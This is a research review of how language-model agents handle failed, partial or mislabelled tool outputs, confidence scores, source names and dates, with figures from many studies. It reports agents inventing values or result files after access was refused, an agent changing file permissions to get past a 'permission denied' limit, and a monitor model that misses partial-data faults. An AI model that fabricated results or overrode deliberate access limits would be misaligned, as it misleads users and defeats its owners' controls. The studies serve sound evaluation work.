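| Timeout | Yes | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Yes | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Yes | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program failed | Yes | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| File or record not found | Yes | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Yes | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

The lack of an error message cannot fully explain the false answers. Malformed data came without an error message, yet it led to about as many false answers as a denied permission, which came with one. Partial data led to more false answers than either, probably because it looked like a complete result.

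The false answers that followed explicit errors are harder to interpret, because they include inventions but would also include ordinary mistakes, such as when an agent found another way to get the answer and then miscalculated. In the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, the model had no other way to get the answer, so any value it gave was unsupported. This difference may account for much of the gap between their rate of zero and the 6 to 15 per cent in the table.

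### A total from half a table

In one task in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, an agent had to report the total revenue in a table. The tool returned only half of the rows, and the agent added them up and reported a total of $32,000 "across all rows". The correct total was $48,750.

The agent's arithmetic was right, and every number it used came from the tool, but it wrongly assumed that it had the whole table. The call returned successfully, with no error and no notice that rows were missing. Because this was a silent error, the case does not test whether agents respect labels.

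A notice such as "half of the rows returned" would have given the agent a reason to query the table again or to report $32,000 as a partial total. It would not have let the agent estimate the full total accurately, because doubling the partial sum gives $64,000, which is $15,250 too high. That error is almost as large as the original shortfall of $16,750.

Agents rarely looked for missing data on their own. In 554 of the 609 runs in which a tool returned partial or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once. These faults were permanent, so repeating the call would not have fixed the data, but other ways of getting it were still available.

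In a further test, Kaynar and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a warning by keeping the task and the point of failure the same and changing only what the tool returned. Agents gave false answers in 35.2 per cent of runs with partial data, 19.8 per cent with an empty result and 16.0 per cent with a message that the data was unavailable. They answered correctly in 42.0 per cent of runs with partial data and 60.5 per cent with the message, while the share of runs without an answer stayed between 23 and 25 per cent. The explicit failure message therefore seems to have prompted agents to find the data elsewhere rather than give up.

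This test still changed the content along with the label. It did not give the agent the same partial rows with a notice attached, which a test of label sensitivity would need to do.

General instructions did not replace a notice from the tool. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, false answers fell from 15 to 6 per cent after a denied permission, but went from 38 to 40 per cent with partial data. An agent that believes it has the whole table has no reason to think the instruction applies.

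When Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning, false answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent overall and from 38 to 52 per cent with partial data. This need not conflict with the finding in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that reasoning models were worse at detection. Kaynar and colleagues compared some reasoning with none, while the paired models in that paper differed in their training and in how long they reasoned.

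### A second model as a check

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor, a second model that was stronger than any of the agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Once an error had appeared, the monitor reviewed each step and could tell the agent to change course. Before the agent submitted its answer, a program checked whether the main figures appeared in any tool output and recalculated totals and averages from the rows the agent had received. The monitor then checked whether the answer addressed the original question. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once.

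Correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent, and false answers fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. The monitor made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, while the agent itself took about 11 steps. The monitor also sometimes interfered with good work. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer false answers with it, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

The monitor helped least with partial data, where false answers fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. Like the agents, it depended on error labels, so it started only after an error, and in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault it never acted. The final checks would not have caught the $32,000 total either, because they compare the answer with the tool outputs, and that figure is exactly the sum of the rows the agent received.

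### Results that are marked as partial

Some coding agents receive a notice when the harness shortens a long output. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) examined 600 published runs by two open-weight models and found 518 such notices. Of these, 468 included advice, such as narrowing the search, and the other 50 only marked the output as incomplete. Agents next ran a narrower query after 76.9 per cent of the notices with advice and 44.0 per cent of those without. No agent repeated the same command.

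These agents clearly responded to the notices, but the figures do not show how well. An agent that carried on without a new query may have already had what it needed, and one that narrowed its query may not have found the missing part. Kumar and Pandey also did not assign the two types of notice at random, so the advice may not explain the whole difference between them. The published runs also exclude agents that reached their step limit, some of which may have handled shortened outputs badly.

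Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, studied the logs of software that connects coding agents to outside services. When a response was too long, the software returned only the first part, and no agent ever asked for the second. This result comes from a single deployment, and the first part may often have been enough. In a separate test on file searches, the default order placed the right file among the first ten results in 86.0 per cent of the cases where the search found it. But an agent that needs every row, as in the revenue example, cannot rely on the first part.

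### Different faults call for different responses

A tool output can be incomplete because a call failed or returned only part of the data. It can also be inconsistent, meaning it looks complete but contradicts other information. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* that these faults need different remedies. If an output is incomplete, the agent should usually retry or work with the data it has. If it is inconsistent, the agent should check an independent source, since the tool may return the same false record again.

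To test one small model, Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues replayed customer-service tasks up to the point where the agent looks up an order, then calculated the probability of each possible next action. In one condition, they replaced the order record with an error message. In another, they changed the order's status to a different valid status, so that the record conflicted with what the customer had said or with the shop's rules.

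The error message changed the model's most likely action at 28 points in the tasks, and at 16 of them the new action was to read the records again. The false status changed it at 15 points. The new action was never to check the records, and at nine of these points it was one that would alter them. The model thus tended to choose a sensible retry after an error message, but a false status with no warning could lead it straight to a mistaken change. The model did not carry out these actions, so the experiment does not show how the tasks would have ended. It also did not test partial data, because its only incomplete output was an error message.

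The right response to an error depends on its type. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes temporary errors, after which the agent should retry if repeating the call is safe, from errors that the agent can fix by changing its request. If the agent can do neither, it should stop and tell the user. In the paper's first experiment, five of the six open models repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37 per cent of cases. When an error message specified the value to change, the same five models corrected it in 2 to 80 per cent of cases.

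When Woo and colleagues removed the failed call from the conversation and described the error in a note beside the user's request, the same five models almost always retried or corrected the call as required. However, this change made two of them worse at stopping when the error was permanent.

An agent that continues after an explicit error can end up making up data. Woo and colleagues asked a coding agent to fetch data and write a result file, but the data service refused access, so any result file had to be made up. Without an added note, the agent wrote one in two of six tasks with Qwen3-8B and in three of six with Qwen3-32B. With a note that it could not fix the error and should tell the user, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The sample is small, but the results without the note differ sharply from the zero rate in Sethi and colleagues' experiment, possibly because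 this agent had to produce a file and run tests on it rather than just answer a question.

A refusal may also be a deliberate limit rather than a fault. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success rate after a denied permission rose from 9.7 to 81.9 per cent. This counted as a recovery in their test environment, but on a company's server the same action could give the agent access to a file that someone had locked on purpose. The agent could not tell from the words "permission denied" whether the refusal was a fault or a deliberate limit.

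## Do confidence scores and reliability grades change what agents accept?

Scores and grades change what agents accept, but in the most direct test the effect was only a few percentage points, and it was clear only when the prompt told agents to consider the labels. Agents have made better use of scores that matched the decision they had to make.

### The same label on every search result

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* includes a test that comes close to measuring label sensitivity. The test gave six models the questions and plausible false search results from the main experiment. The harness added a reliability field to every search result. The field had the same value throughout a run, either a score of 0.10, 0.50 or 0.95 or a grade of "low" or "high". The prompt contained an extra sentence: "When choosing your answer, consider the stated reliability of each search result."

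The researchers then repeated the test with the same labels but without that sentence. The table gives the average adoption rates for the six models.

| Label on every result | With the instruction | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 75.4% |
| Score of 0.10 | 71.5% | 75.3% |
| Score of 0.50 | 71.8% | 74.7% |
| Score of 0.95 | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| Grade of "low" | 70.3% | 73.8% |
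| Grade of "high" | 74.9% | 74.6% |

Isolating the effect of the label itself requires comparing two labels under the same prompt. With the instruction, the gap was 2.2 points between the lowest and highest scores (73.7 − 71.5) and 4.6 points between the grades (74.9 − 70.3). All six models adopted fewer false answers under "low" than under "high". When the researchers compared only questions on which the false answer had reached the agent under both labels, the gaps were 2.3 and 4.4 points. Only the gap between the grades remained statistically significant after they corrected for their 154 comparisons.

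Adoption was 3.9 points lower with a score of 0.10 and the reliability instruction than the 75.4 per cent recorded with neither, but this difference cannot be attributed to the score alone. The instruction may make an agent warier whatever the label. Adding it lowered adoption by 3.8 points when the score was 0.10 and by 2.1 points when the score was 0.95. GPT-OSS-20B adopted 81.4 per cent of false answers with no label and no instruction, and 74.6 per cent with the instruction and a "high" grade on every result. The "high" grade is unlikely to have made the model trust the results less.

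Without the instruction, no label had a significant average effect. The gap between the grades shrank to 0.8 points, and the gap between the extreme scores shrank to 0.5.

Even the larger gaps are much smaller than the scores justify. In the earlier example with eleven possible answers, a search result that is 95 per cent reliable should raise the agent's belief in a rival answer from 0.02 to about 0.79, so the agent should switch to that answer. A result that is 10 per cent reliable should leave the belief at about 0.02, and the agent should keep its original answer. The six models could answer about half of the questions without searching, so agents that took the scores at face value would probably have shown a gap of tens of points.

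Agents have some good reasons to respond less to the labels. The labels came with no explanation of who had assigned them or how, so an agent could reasonably doubt them. Several weak sources that agree may be better evidence than one. An agent with no answer of its own may do best to repeat a doubtful result when the prompt requires a short answer. These reasons are weaker for questions the model could already answer.

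### What a low label costs when the content is right

The harness labelled only false search results, so the test cannot show whether agents tell good results from bad ones. An agent that rejected everything marked "low" would do very well, but would also reject true results with overcautious labels. The agents also never saw a list that mixed results graded "high" and "low", which is where a grade would be most useful.

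Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, attached confidence scores to both right and wrong content, but the content was a model's own mathematical reasoning rather than a tool output. Four small open models solved problems step by step and produced a confidence score after each step. Theron cut off a solution after a chosen step, changed the score to 10 or 95 per cent, and let the model continue.

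After a wrong step, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right final answer in 20.8 per cent of continuations with the low score and 10.6 per cent with the high one. After a correct step, the figures were 68.8 per cent with the low score and 81.8 per cent with the high one. Compared with the high score, the low score raised accuracy by 10.2 points after a wrong step and lowered it by 13.0 points after a correct one.

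Suppose that a share *p* of the steps that receive a low score are actually wrong. The average change in accuracy is then

10.2*p* − 13.0(1 − *p*)

which is zero when *p* = 0.56. Low scores help this model only if more than 56 per cent of them are deserved. For the other three models, the break-even share ranged from 36 to 67 per cent. A test that labels only false results is equivalent to setting *p* to 1, so it measures the benefit of a low label and leaves out the cost.

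Unlike the agents with labelled search results, Theron's models responded to the scores without being told to, possibly because the scores appeared to be the models' own. But the models were poor at producing such scores themselves. At the step where they first went wrong, their average stated confidence was between 95 and 99.9 per cent.

### Adding labels one kind at a time

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, tested confidence scores alongside several other labels. In their main experiment, the software retrieved text once and placed it in the model's prompt (retrieval-augmented generation). GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, all now old models, gave over 24,000 responses to questions from six sets.

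The experiment had five levels, each adding something to the one before. The table shows results for two question sets, averaged over the two GPT-4.1 models. TempLAMA asks for facts at a given date, such as which team a player was in. MuSiQue asks questions that require several linked facts. The first row gives the F1 score, here out of 1 rather than 100, and each later row gives the change from the row above.

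| Level | What the model received | TempLAMA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| G0 | Ordinary passages | 0.717 | 0.315 |
| G1 | Separate facts in JSON, a data format, with label fields left blank | −0.008 | −0.078 |
| G2 | Dates between which each fact was valid | +0.220 | −0.013 |
| G3 | Confidence scores and notes on conflicting sources | −0.005 | +0.010 |
| G4 | Source, extraction date and number of checks | −0.011 | +0.049 |

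When the prompt named the label fields but did not explain how to use them, confidence scores made almost no difference. The changes at G3 are no larger than their standard errors, and they include any effect of the conflict notes.

Dates, by contrast, account for the whole gain on TempLAMA, where a model can often find the answer by checking which fact was valid in the year of the question. The full set of labels helped the weaker model more, raising GPT-4.1-mini's score by 0.273 and GPT-4.1's by 0.120. When Zerhoudi and colleagues used less precise validity dates from the public database Wikidata, the gain was 0.080 rather than 0.235.

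On TimeQA, another set of questions about facts that change over time, scores instead fell by 0.045 between ordinary passages and dated facts. These questions require a model to follow events through a passage, and most of the loss (0.035) came from splitting the passages into separate facts with no labels (G1) rather than from the dates.

The same caution applies to the paper's broader conclusion that adding labels tends to reduce accuracy. Models scored lower with all the labels than with ordinary passages on five of the six question sets, but on two of those the losses were only 0.006 and 0.010. On MuSiQue, the change of format did more harm than any label. Replacing JSON with simple headings and lists at G1 raised the score by 0.086, enough to undo the loss. A better plan for dividing a MuSiQue question into searches raised the score by 0.090, more than any label did.

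### When a model followed the score to the wrong answer

Zerhoudi and colleagues also examined how often the models mentioned each label in their reasoning. With the ordinary prompt and all the labels present, GPT-4.1-mini mentioned dates in 50 per cent of responses, confidence scores in 14 per cent and sources in none. When the researchers told the model to use the labels and give more weight to claims with higher confidence, it mentioned confidence in 70 per cent of responses and sources in only 3 per cent.

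Accuracy fell by 0.192 on TempLAMA and 0.032 on MuSiQue. The instruction removed most of the 0.273 that the full set of labels had added to this model's TempLAMA score.

For example, one question asked which team the American football player Peyton Manning played for as of 2012, the year he moved from the Indianapolis Colts to the Denver Broncos. Given ordinary passages that contradicted each other, GPT-4.1-mini wrongly chose the Colts, the team it read about first. When the facts had validity dates, it correctly chose the Broncos. When the researchers added confidence scores and told the model to weigh claims by them, it went back to the Colts. The Colts record was valid from 2010 and had a confidence of 0.9, while the Broncos record was valid from 2012 but had a lower score.

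Suppose the lower score was 0.6. If the Broncos record is right, Manning was not with the Colts on the date in question. The probability that he was still with the Colts is therefore at most 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, even if he certainly played for them in 2010, so the Broncos are the better answer. Comparing 0.9 directly with 0.6 is a mistake because the scores concern different dates.

Zerhoudi and colleagues judged that the instructed model used confidence scores correctly 94 per cent of the time, and concluded that a model can process a label correctly and still give a worse answer. For the Manning question, "correctly" seems too generous. The model read the score accurately but treated confidence in an old fact as confidence in the answer. The instruction encouraged this mistake by telling the model to favour high scores without telling it to rule out facts from the wrong period first.

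In another experiment, the researchers inverted every confidence score, so that the most trusted facts appeared to be the least trusted. Answer accuracy did not change across 3,000 questions, as expected if the models were ignoring the scores, which they mostly did with the ordinary prompt. The result would be surprising for a model that followed the instruction, because inverted scores should have changed its answer from the Colts to the Broncos. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models ignore confidence scores by default, but weak evidence for the paper's further claim that accurate scores do as much harm as inaccurate ones, because a score's accuracy can only matter if the model uses it.

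Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that a model's training determines which labels it can use. Language models learn by predicting the next word, which often requires comparing dates. For example, to continue "In 2019, the president was", a model needs to know who held office then. Scores between 0 and 1 are also common in text, but predicting the next word seldom requires preferring a claim marked 0.9 over one marked 0.6. A model can therefore apply this preference when told to, but does not do so on its own. Predicting the next word requires judging a source's reliability even less often, so the hypothesis predicts that models will ignore source labels even when instructed to use them.

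They also propose that labels compete for the model's attention, so that an easy score can displace a more useful date. They did not measure attention, and they present the whole account as a hypothesis. It is based on three kinds of label, but others could test its predictions. For example, it predicts that models will use geographic distance well without prompting and ignore a note that a paper has passed peer review.

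Two of the study's results do not fit this account well. Without instruction, the rate at which models mentioned confidence scores ranged from 14 to 49 per cent across families, so whether a label is usable may depend heavily on the model. GPT-4.1-mini's score on MuSiQue also rose by 0.049 when the researchers added source information, which the model never mentioned. They attribute about 40 per cent of that gain to removing a distracting identification field. The rest of the gain suggests that a label can affect an answer without appearing in the reasoning, in which case counting mentions would miss some of the labels' use. Models trained to reason at length may also behave differently.

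### Scores that agents could act on

Vinod, Ding and Stengel-Eskin (2026) report more encouraging results in *CALVERT*. Their system, CalVerT, gives an agent scores for its draft answer while it works. The agent divides a question into smaller ones, and at each turn it accepts the draft, searches for more evidence, rewrites the draft, or divides the question further.

The harness provides two kinds of score. A confidence score combines the model's own judgement of its answer with how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. A support score comes from a separate model, which checks each claim in the draft against the retrieved text. The system sets no thresholds, so the agent decides how to use these scores.

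In one example, the agent had to find out who played the girlfriend of Michael J. Fox's character in *Back to the Future*. Without scores, it searched once and accepted Elisabeth Shue, who took over the role in the second film. With scores, its first answer was Molly Ringwald, which had a confidence score of 0.22, so it searched. Its next draft, Lea Thompson, had a support score of only 0.35, so it tried a rewrite and then another search. It then accepted Claudia Wells, the correct answer, which had a support score of 0.93.

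Vinod and colleagues tested two open models on 300 questions from each of four sets. The table shows how the scores changed accuracy (F1, out of 100) and the average number of turns.

| Question set | Mistral-24B: accuracy | Mistral-24B: turns | Qwen3-32B: accuracy | Qwen3-32B: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | −2.7 | −2.61 | +1.4 | −1.26 |
| 2Wiki | +2.8 | −0.60 | +3.7 | −1.87 |
| MuSiQue | +2.0 | +0.23 | −0.2 | −0.64 |
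| WiTQA | +1.7 | +0.30 | +4.7 | +0.25 |

The gains in accuracy were modest. Only three of the eight changes have a 95 per cent interval that excludes zero: Qwen3-32B's gains on 2Wiki and WiTQA, and Mistral-24B's loss on HotpotQA. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also gained between 2.0 and 13.2 points on 100 questions from each of two sets.

The effect on the agents' choices was clearer. They mostly took fewer turns on the three datasets whose questions require several facts, where they had tended to search too much. They searched more often on WiTQA, whose questions require a single fact, because they had been relying too heavily on memory. General caution would not produce both changes. On HotpotQA, the drafts that Qwen3-32B accepted had an average confidence of 0.98, while those that led it to search averaged 0.59.

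However, producing the scores increased total computation by 159 to 247 per cent in the four comparisons where Vinod and colleagues measured it, even though the agent usually took fewer turns.

The scores may not explain all of the improvement either. The prompt with scores also advised the agent to accept an answer when confidence was high and the evidence supported it, and to search when either was lacking. The prompt without scores told the agent to accept an answer when it believed the answer was correct. As in the test with labelled search results, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the advice about using them.

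### A random number as a control

In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) separated the effect of the information in a score from the effect of showing any number. A small open model scored each of an agent's tool calls for correctness, and the harness returned the score with the tool's result. The agent's success rate rose from 39.9 to 51.8 per cent on tasks that required shell commands, and from 59.5 to 73.1 per cent on AppWorld, a set of coding tasks.

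The researchers then replaced the scores with random numbers between 0 and 1. On the shell tasks, the agent's success rate was 7.8 points higher with the real scores than with the random ones, so the agent was using the information in them. On AppWorld, random numbers worked just as well as the real scores, which were no better than chance at identifying errors there. The 13.7-point gain must therefore have come from something else, perhaps extra checking prompted by seeing a score.

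Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by how the tools failed. Faulty code in AppWorld usually produced an error message that already diagnosed the problem. Half of the wrong shell commands produced no error text, so the score was often the only sign of a problem. Scores on tool outputs therefore seem most useful for errors that produce no message. The AppWorld result is also a reason for caution about other studies. CalVerT had no random-number control, so some of its gains could have the same cause.

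### Why did scores help in one study and not in another?

The results for CalVerT and those of Zerhoudi and colleagues differ less than they first appear to. Both studies used HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and CalVerT did not reliably improve accuracy on either. Its clear gains were on 2Wiki and WiTQA, which Zerhoudi and colleagues did not use. The studies still differ in whether scores led to better decisions.

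The choice of models is at most part of the explanation, because both studies tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B. Model size seems to matter. Before training, Qwen3-8B did worse with CalVerT's scores than without them. Vinod and colleagues then trained it with rewards for correct answers reached in few steps, and it scored 45.6 on HotpotQA with the scores, compared with 39.7 after the same training without them. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) had already fine-tuned models to use credibility labels on retrieved documents.

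Better calibration does not explain the difference, although CalVerT stands for "calibrated verifier telemetry". As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If a tool is right 80 per cent of the time and marks every output 0.8, its scores are calibrated, but they cannot help an agent find the wrong outputs because they are no lower for wrong outputs than for right ones.

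Of CalVerT's two scores, the confidence score was better calibrated in separate tests, with an average gap of 0.094 between stated and actual accuracy, compared with 0.139 for the support score. But the support score was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, at 0.948 compared with 0.844, where 0.5 is chance. Vinod and colleagues also gave the scores to Qwen3-32B on 2Wiki. Its accuracy was 66.0 without scores, 60.4 with only the support score, 39.2 with only the confidence score, and 69.7 with both.

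The collapse with the confidence score was probably due more to timing than to calibration. The harness calculated that score once for each smaller question, from the model's memory, before the agent searched, so a low score stayed low however much evidence the agent found. Vinod and colleagues report that the agent kept rewriting drafts and dividing questions until it ran out of turns. The support score changed whenever the draft or the evidence did, so a successful search could raise it.

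The placement of the scores may also matter. CalVerT displays them in a separate part of the prompt just before the agent chooses an action, while Zerhoudi and colleagues put them in one of several fields attached to each fact. But Zhao and colleagues returned their scores with the tool's result and still saw a benefit, so a score can be useful without a separate display. None of these studies tested placement directly by moving the same score from one place to another.

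The actions available to the agent are a more promising explanation. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' main experiment, the model had to answer from the facts it was given, so a low score could only lead it to choose a different fact. Agents with labelled search results could search again, but the new results contained the same false answer and carried the same label. CalVerT's agent could look for better evidence and see whether its support score improved. But more actions alone are not enough, because the agent with only a confidence score had all four actions and did much worse.

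The most important factor seems to be whether the score is relevant to the decision the agent has to make. Confidence from memory is a good guide to whether to search, but not to whether an answer should be accepted after searching. This would explain why the same kind of confidence score did so much harm on 2Wiki but helped elsewhere. When Vinod and colleagues used it to decide when to search in five existing systems, accuracy on 100 HotpotQA questions rose by 1.4 to 15.4 points in four of them and fell by 1.0 point in the other. It also did no harm on WiTQA, where the agent only had to choose between answering from memory and searching. The Manning error is similar, because the model used confidence about 2010 to answer a question about 2012. This explanation fits the results better than calibration or model choice, but it comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways.

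## Do source names, dates and written warnings work better than scores?

Dates can work much better than scores. In the cleanest test, showing the year of each stored fact raised one model's accuracy from 33 to 98 per cent. Source names influence models mainly when they must choose between two conflicting claims, and a model may favour the weaker source's claim if it appears twice. Agents seem to heed some written warnings, although the main studies didn't compare the same tool with and without one.

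### Which source does a model believe?

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how source names affect which of two conflicting facts a model chooses. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, building or event that differed in one value, such as a date of birth. They recorded the probability of each answer, first without sources and then with an invented source on each table.

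The test measures label sensitivity directly, as the change in the probability a model gives a value when the tables name their sources. For example, if a model gives a value a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source, and 0.62 when that value comes from a government agency and the other from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 12 points. The test covered 7,440 pairs of facts, each in both table orders.

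All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users below them. Eleven models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

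The ranking shows which sources the models tended to favour. It does not measure accuracy, because the facts were invented and neither source was right, and an individual can know more than an institution. What the models said about credibility also did not always predict what they did. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model named one source as more credible but favoured the other when the two conflicted.

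### Repetition can outweigh the source

Schuster and colleagues then showed the models one copy of the government table and two copies of the social media table. All 13 models now favoured the social media version. The second copy moved the probability by an average of 30 points, even though it came from the same user and added no evidence. When the two copies carried different users' names, the shift was 34 points. When both names appeared above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government version.

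The models therefore responded much more to the number of copies than to the number of sources. Suppose there are two possible answers, the agency is right 80 per cent of the time, and each user is right 70 per cent of the time. The agency's evidence has odds of 4 to 1, while one user's has odds of about 2.3 to 1, however often that user repeats the claim. Two independent users who agree have combined odds of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which outweighs the agency. A model that weighed sources this way would give the repeated table no extra weight, but would give weight to the second name wherever it appeared.

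Telling the models to assess each source and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained one of the smallest models, Gemma-3-4B, to ignore repetition. They kept a frozen copy as a "teacher" and trained another copy, the "student", on 1,500 pairs of conflicting facts. The student saw each conflict with and without a repeated table. Training minimised

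0.2 × (distance from the teacher without repetition) + 0.8 × (distance from the teacher with repetition)

where distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In both terms, the target is the teacher's answer to the version without repetition. The first term preserves the model's existing source preferences, and the second teaches it to give the same answer when a table appears twice.

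The student trained on newspapers and private individuals, but the test used government agencies and social media users. The test prompt also told the trained model to consider its sources. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Government compared with | Preference before | Preference after | Repetition effect before | Repetition effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source | 29.6 | 21.5 | 45.9 | 9.6 |
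| Social media user | 3.4 | 9.1 | 33.2 | 7.2 |

After training, the repetition effect was 79.2 per cent smaller in the first comparison and 78.3 per cent smaller in the second. The model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for the government over no source. Repetition had been stronger than the preference for the government in both comparisons before training. It was weaker in both afterwards, although the difference was only about 2 points in the comparison with social media users.

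These gains come from both the training and the new prompt, so the training alone may have achieved less. Deleting duplicate tables would also have solved the problem in this simple setting. Real search results are harder to clean up, because several pages may repeat one claim in different words. The models also answered without written reasoning or tools, so an agent that can investigate a conflict may behave differently.

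### When the only source is a bad one

Sometimes an agent should reject the only answer it has found because of the source label. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested this in *The SMeL Test*, on models that are now old. They used GPT-4o to write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. Each document had a web address that matched its supposed source, and the prompts told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

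The table shows the error rates for fan fiction in three tasks. In the first, only the story contained the answer, so the model should have said it did not know. In the second, a Britannica-style article gave a different answer. In the third, the model wrote a factual summary from both documents and should have left out anything that appeared only in the story.

| Model | Story alone | Story contradicted by encyclopedia | Summary of both |
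|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

The models were much better at choosing the encyclopedia over the story than at rejecting the story when they had no other source. All the models could identify the better sources when asked directly, so ignorance of the sources does not explain this gap. While producing one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is "not a factual source" but still included a grant programme that appeared only in the story.

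Schuster and colleagues also found that models were unlikely to withhold an answer. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10 per cent, even when two tables conflicted and neither had a source.

In the SMeL Test, the writing style changed along with the web address, so the successes can't all be attributed to the addresses. A story with dialogue looks less reliable than an encyclopedia entry, whatever its address. In a further test, Ahdritz and Kleiman used 413 pairs of real news articles, which were closer in style, and inserted a small contradiction into each pair. GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8 per cent on these articles, compared with an average of 20.3 per cent on the invented documents. The higher rate is consistent with some reliance on style, but the articles also differed from the invented documents in other ways.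 Swapping the addresses while keeping the text the same would have isolated the effect of the addresses.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate also rose, from 9.3 to 24.0 per cent, but the test counted "I don't know" as an error, and the model gave that answer in 22 per cent of cases. The higher rate therefore does not mean that it accepted more false claims. When asked to explain, it usually described the Reuters article as more trustworthy, but it did not use this information to choose an answer.

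### Does a high search rank act as a label?

An agent could also treat a search result's position as an unstated mark of quality. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four invented webs with 15,476 articles in total, so that agents could not answer from memory. The agents could search and read freely to answer 587 questions. In one condition, the harness placed a single false article at the top of the first set of search results.

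When the false article was present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent, and o3's from 48.4 to 16.7 per cent. The agents had up to 100 rounds of tool use, but they hardly searched more with the false article than without it. GPT-5 averaged 6.6 tool calls with it and 6.5 without it. The agents' stated confidence also remained high. People who used the same search tool scored 98 per cent without the false article and 93 per cent with it. The human results came from a small sample from one of the four webs, but they show the questions were answerable.

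One article can clearly do great damage, but Shah and Ozgur never placed the same article lower in the results, so their experiment can't show how much of the damage was due to rank. They also wrote the article specifically for the question, so it may have been persuasive in any position. They present reliance on rank as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

### Old and current facts with their dates

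The evidence for dates is stronger. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) studied agents that store facts and later retrieve several versions of the same one. For example, an agent's memory might contain "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". If someone asks which team the cyclist rides for now, neither sentence shows which is newer.

The test used 468 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. Two models received up to five stored statements for each question and had to give the current value. They did this once without dates and once with the year attached to each statement. The table compares three ways of choosing the statements.

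| Statements shown | Qwen2.5-14B: no dates | Qwen2.5-14B: dates | GLM-4.6: no dates | GLM-4.6: dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All versions, newest first | 32.7% | 98.3% | 68.4% | 95.7% |
| All versions, by similarity to the question | 55.8% | 95.9% | 61.1% | 95.7% |
| Newest version only | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 97.4% |

In the first row, adding the year raised accuracy by 65.6 points for Qwen and 27.3 points for GLM. The statements and their order stayed the same, so these gains directly measure label sensitivity. With dates, both models did nearly as well when shown every version as when shown only the newest. Without any statements, they answered only 8.8 and 24.4 per cent of the questions correctly, so they were not relying on memory.

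Qwen's accuracy of 32.7 per cent is worse than guessing between two versions would usually achieve, and the order of the statements seems to be the reason. Putting the newest statements first lowered its accuracy by 22.9 points compared with sorting by similarity. When Murshed reversed the order in which the model saw the statements, this loss became a gain of 13.9 points. Qwen seems to have picked whichever version came later in the list more often, so it is risky to assume that models always treat the first result as the best. However, a list of short statements differs from a page of search results, where an agent has to choose which results to open.

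The gains from dates are many times larger than the gaps of 2 to 5 points between high and low reliability labels on search results. However, each run put the same label on every result, while Murshed's dates separated the right statement from the wrong ones. The questions also asked for the current value, and the newest statement was always correct, so choosing the newest statement solved every case. A fairer comparison would give the same two statements either dates or scores, such as 0.9 for the current team and 0.4 for the old one. Zerhoudi and colleagues came closer to this by adding scores to facts that already had dates, and the scores didn't improve the results further.

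The rule "choose the newest" fails when a date is wrong or refers to something else. For example, a page updated yesterday may repeat a five-year-old figure. A newer date can also make an outdated note more persuasive, as in Hu and Ramachandran's experiment. Some agents cannot use dates at all. Murshed found that Mem0, a widely used memory system, returned no date showing when a fact was valid. Another system, Graphiti, recorded which facts were out of date, but its default search did not use those records.

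### Warnings in a tool's description

A warning can also apply to everything a tool returns. In *PlanBench-XL*, the set of retail tasks mentioned earlier, each of the 185 working tools had five unreliable counterparts, 925 in all, with descriptions that openly stated what was wrong. Some were deprecated, worked only under special conditions, or used an outdated copy of the data. Others returned the wrong field, or an estimate or preview instead of the final value.

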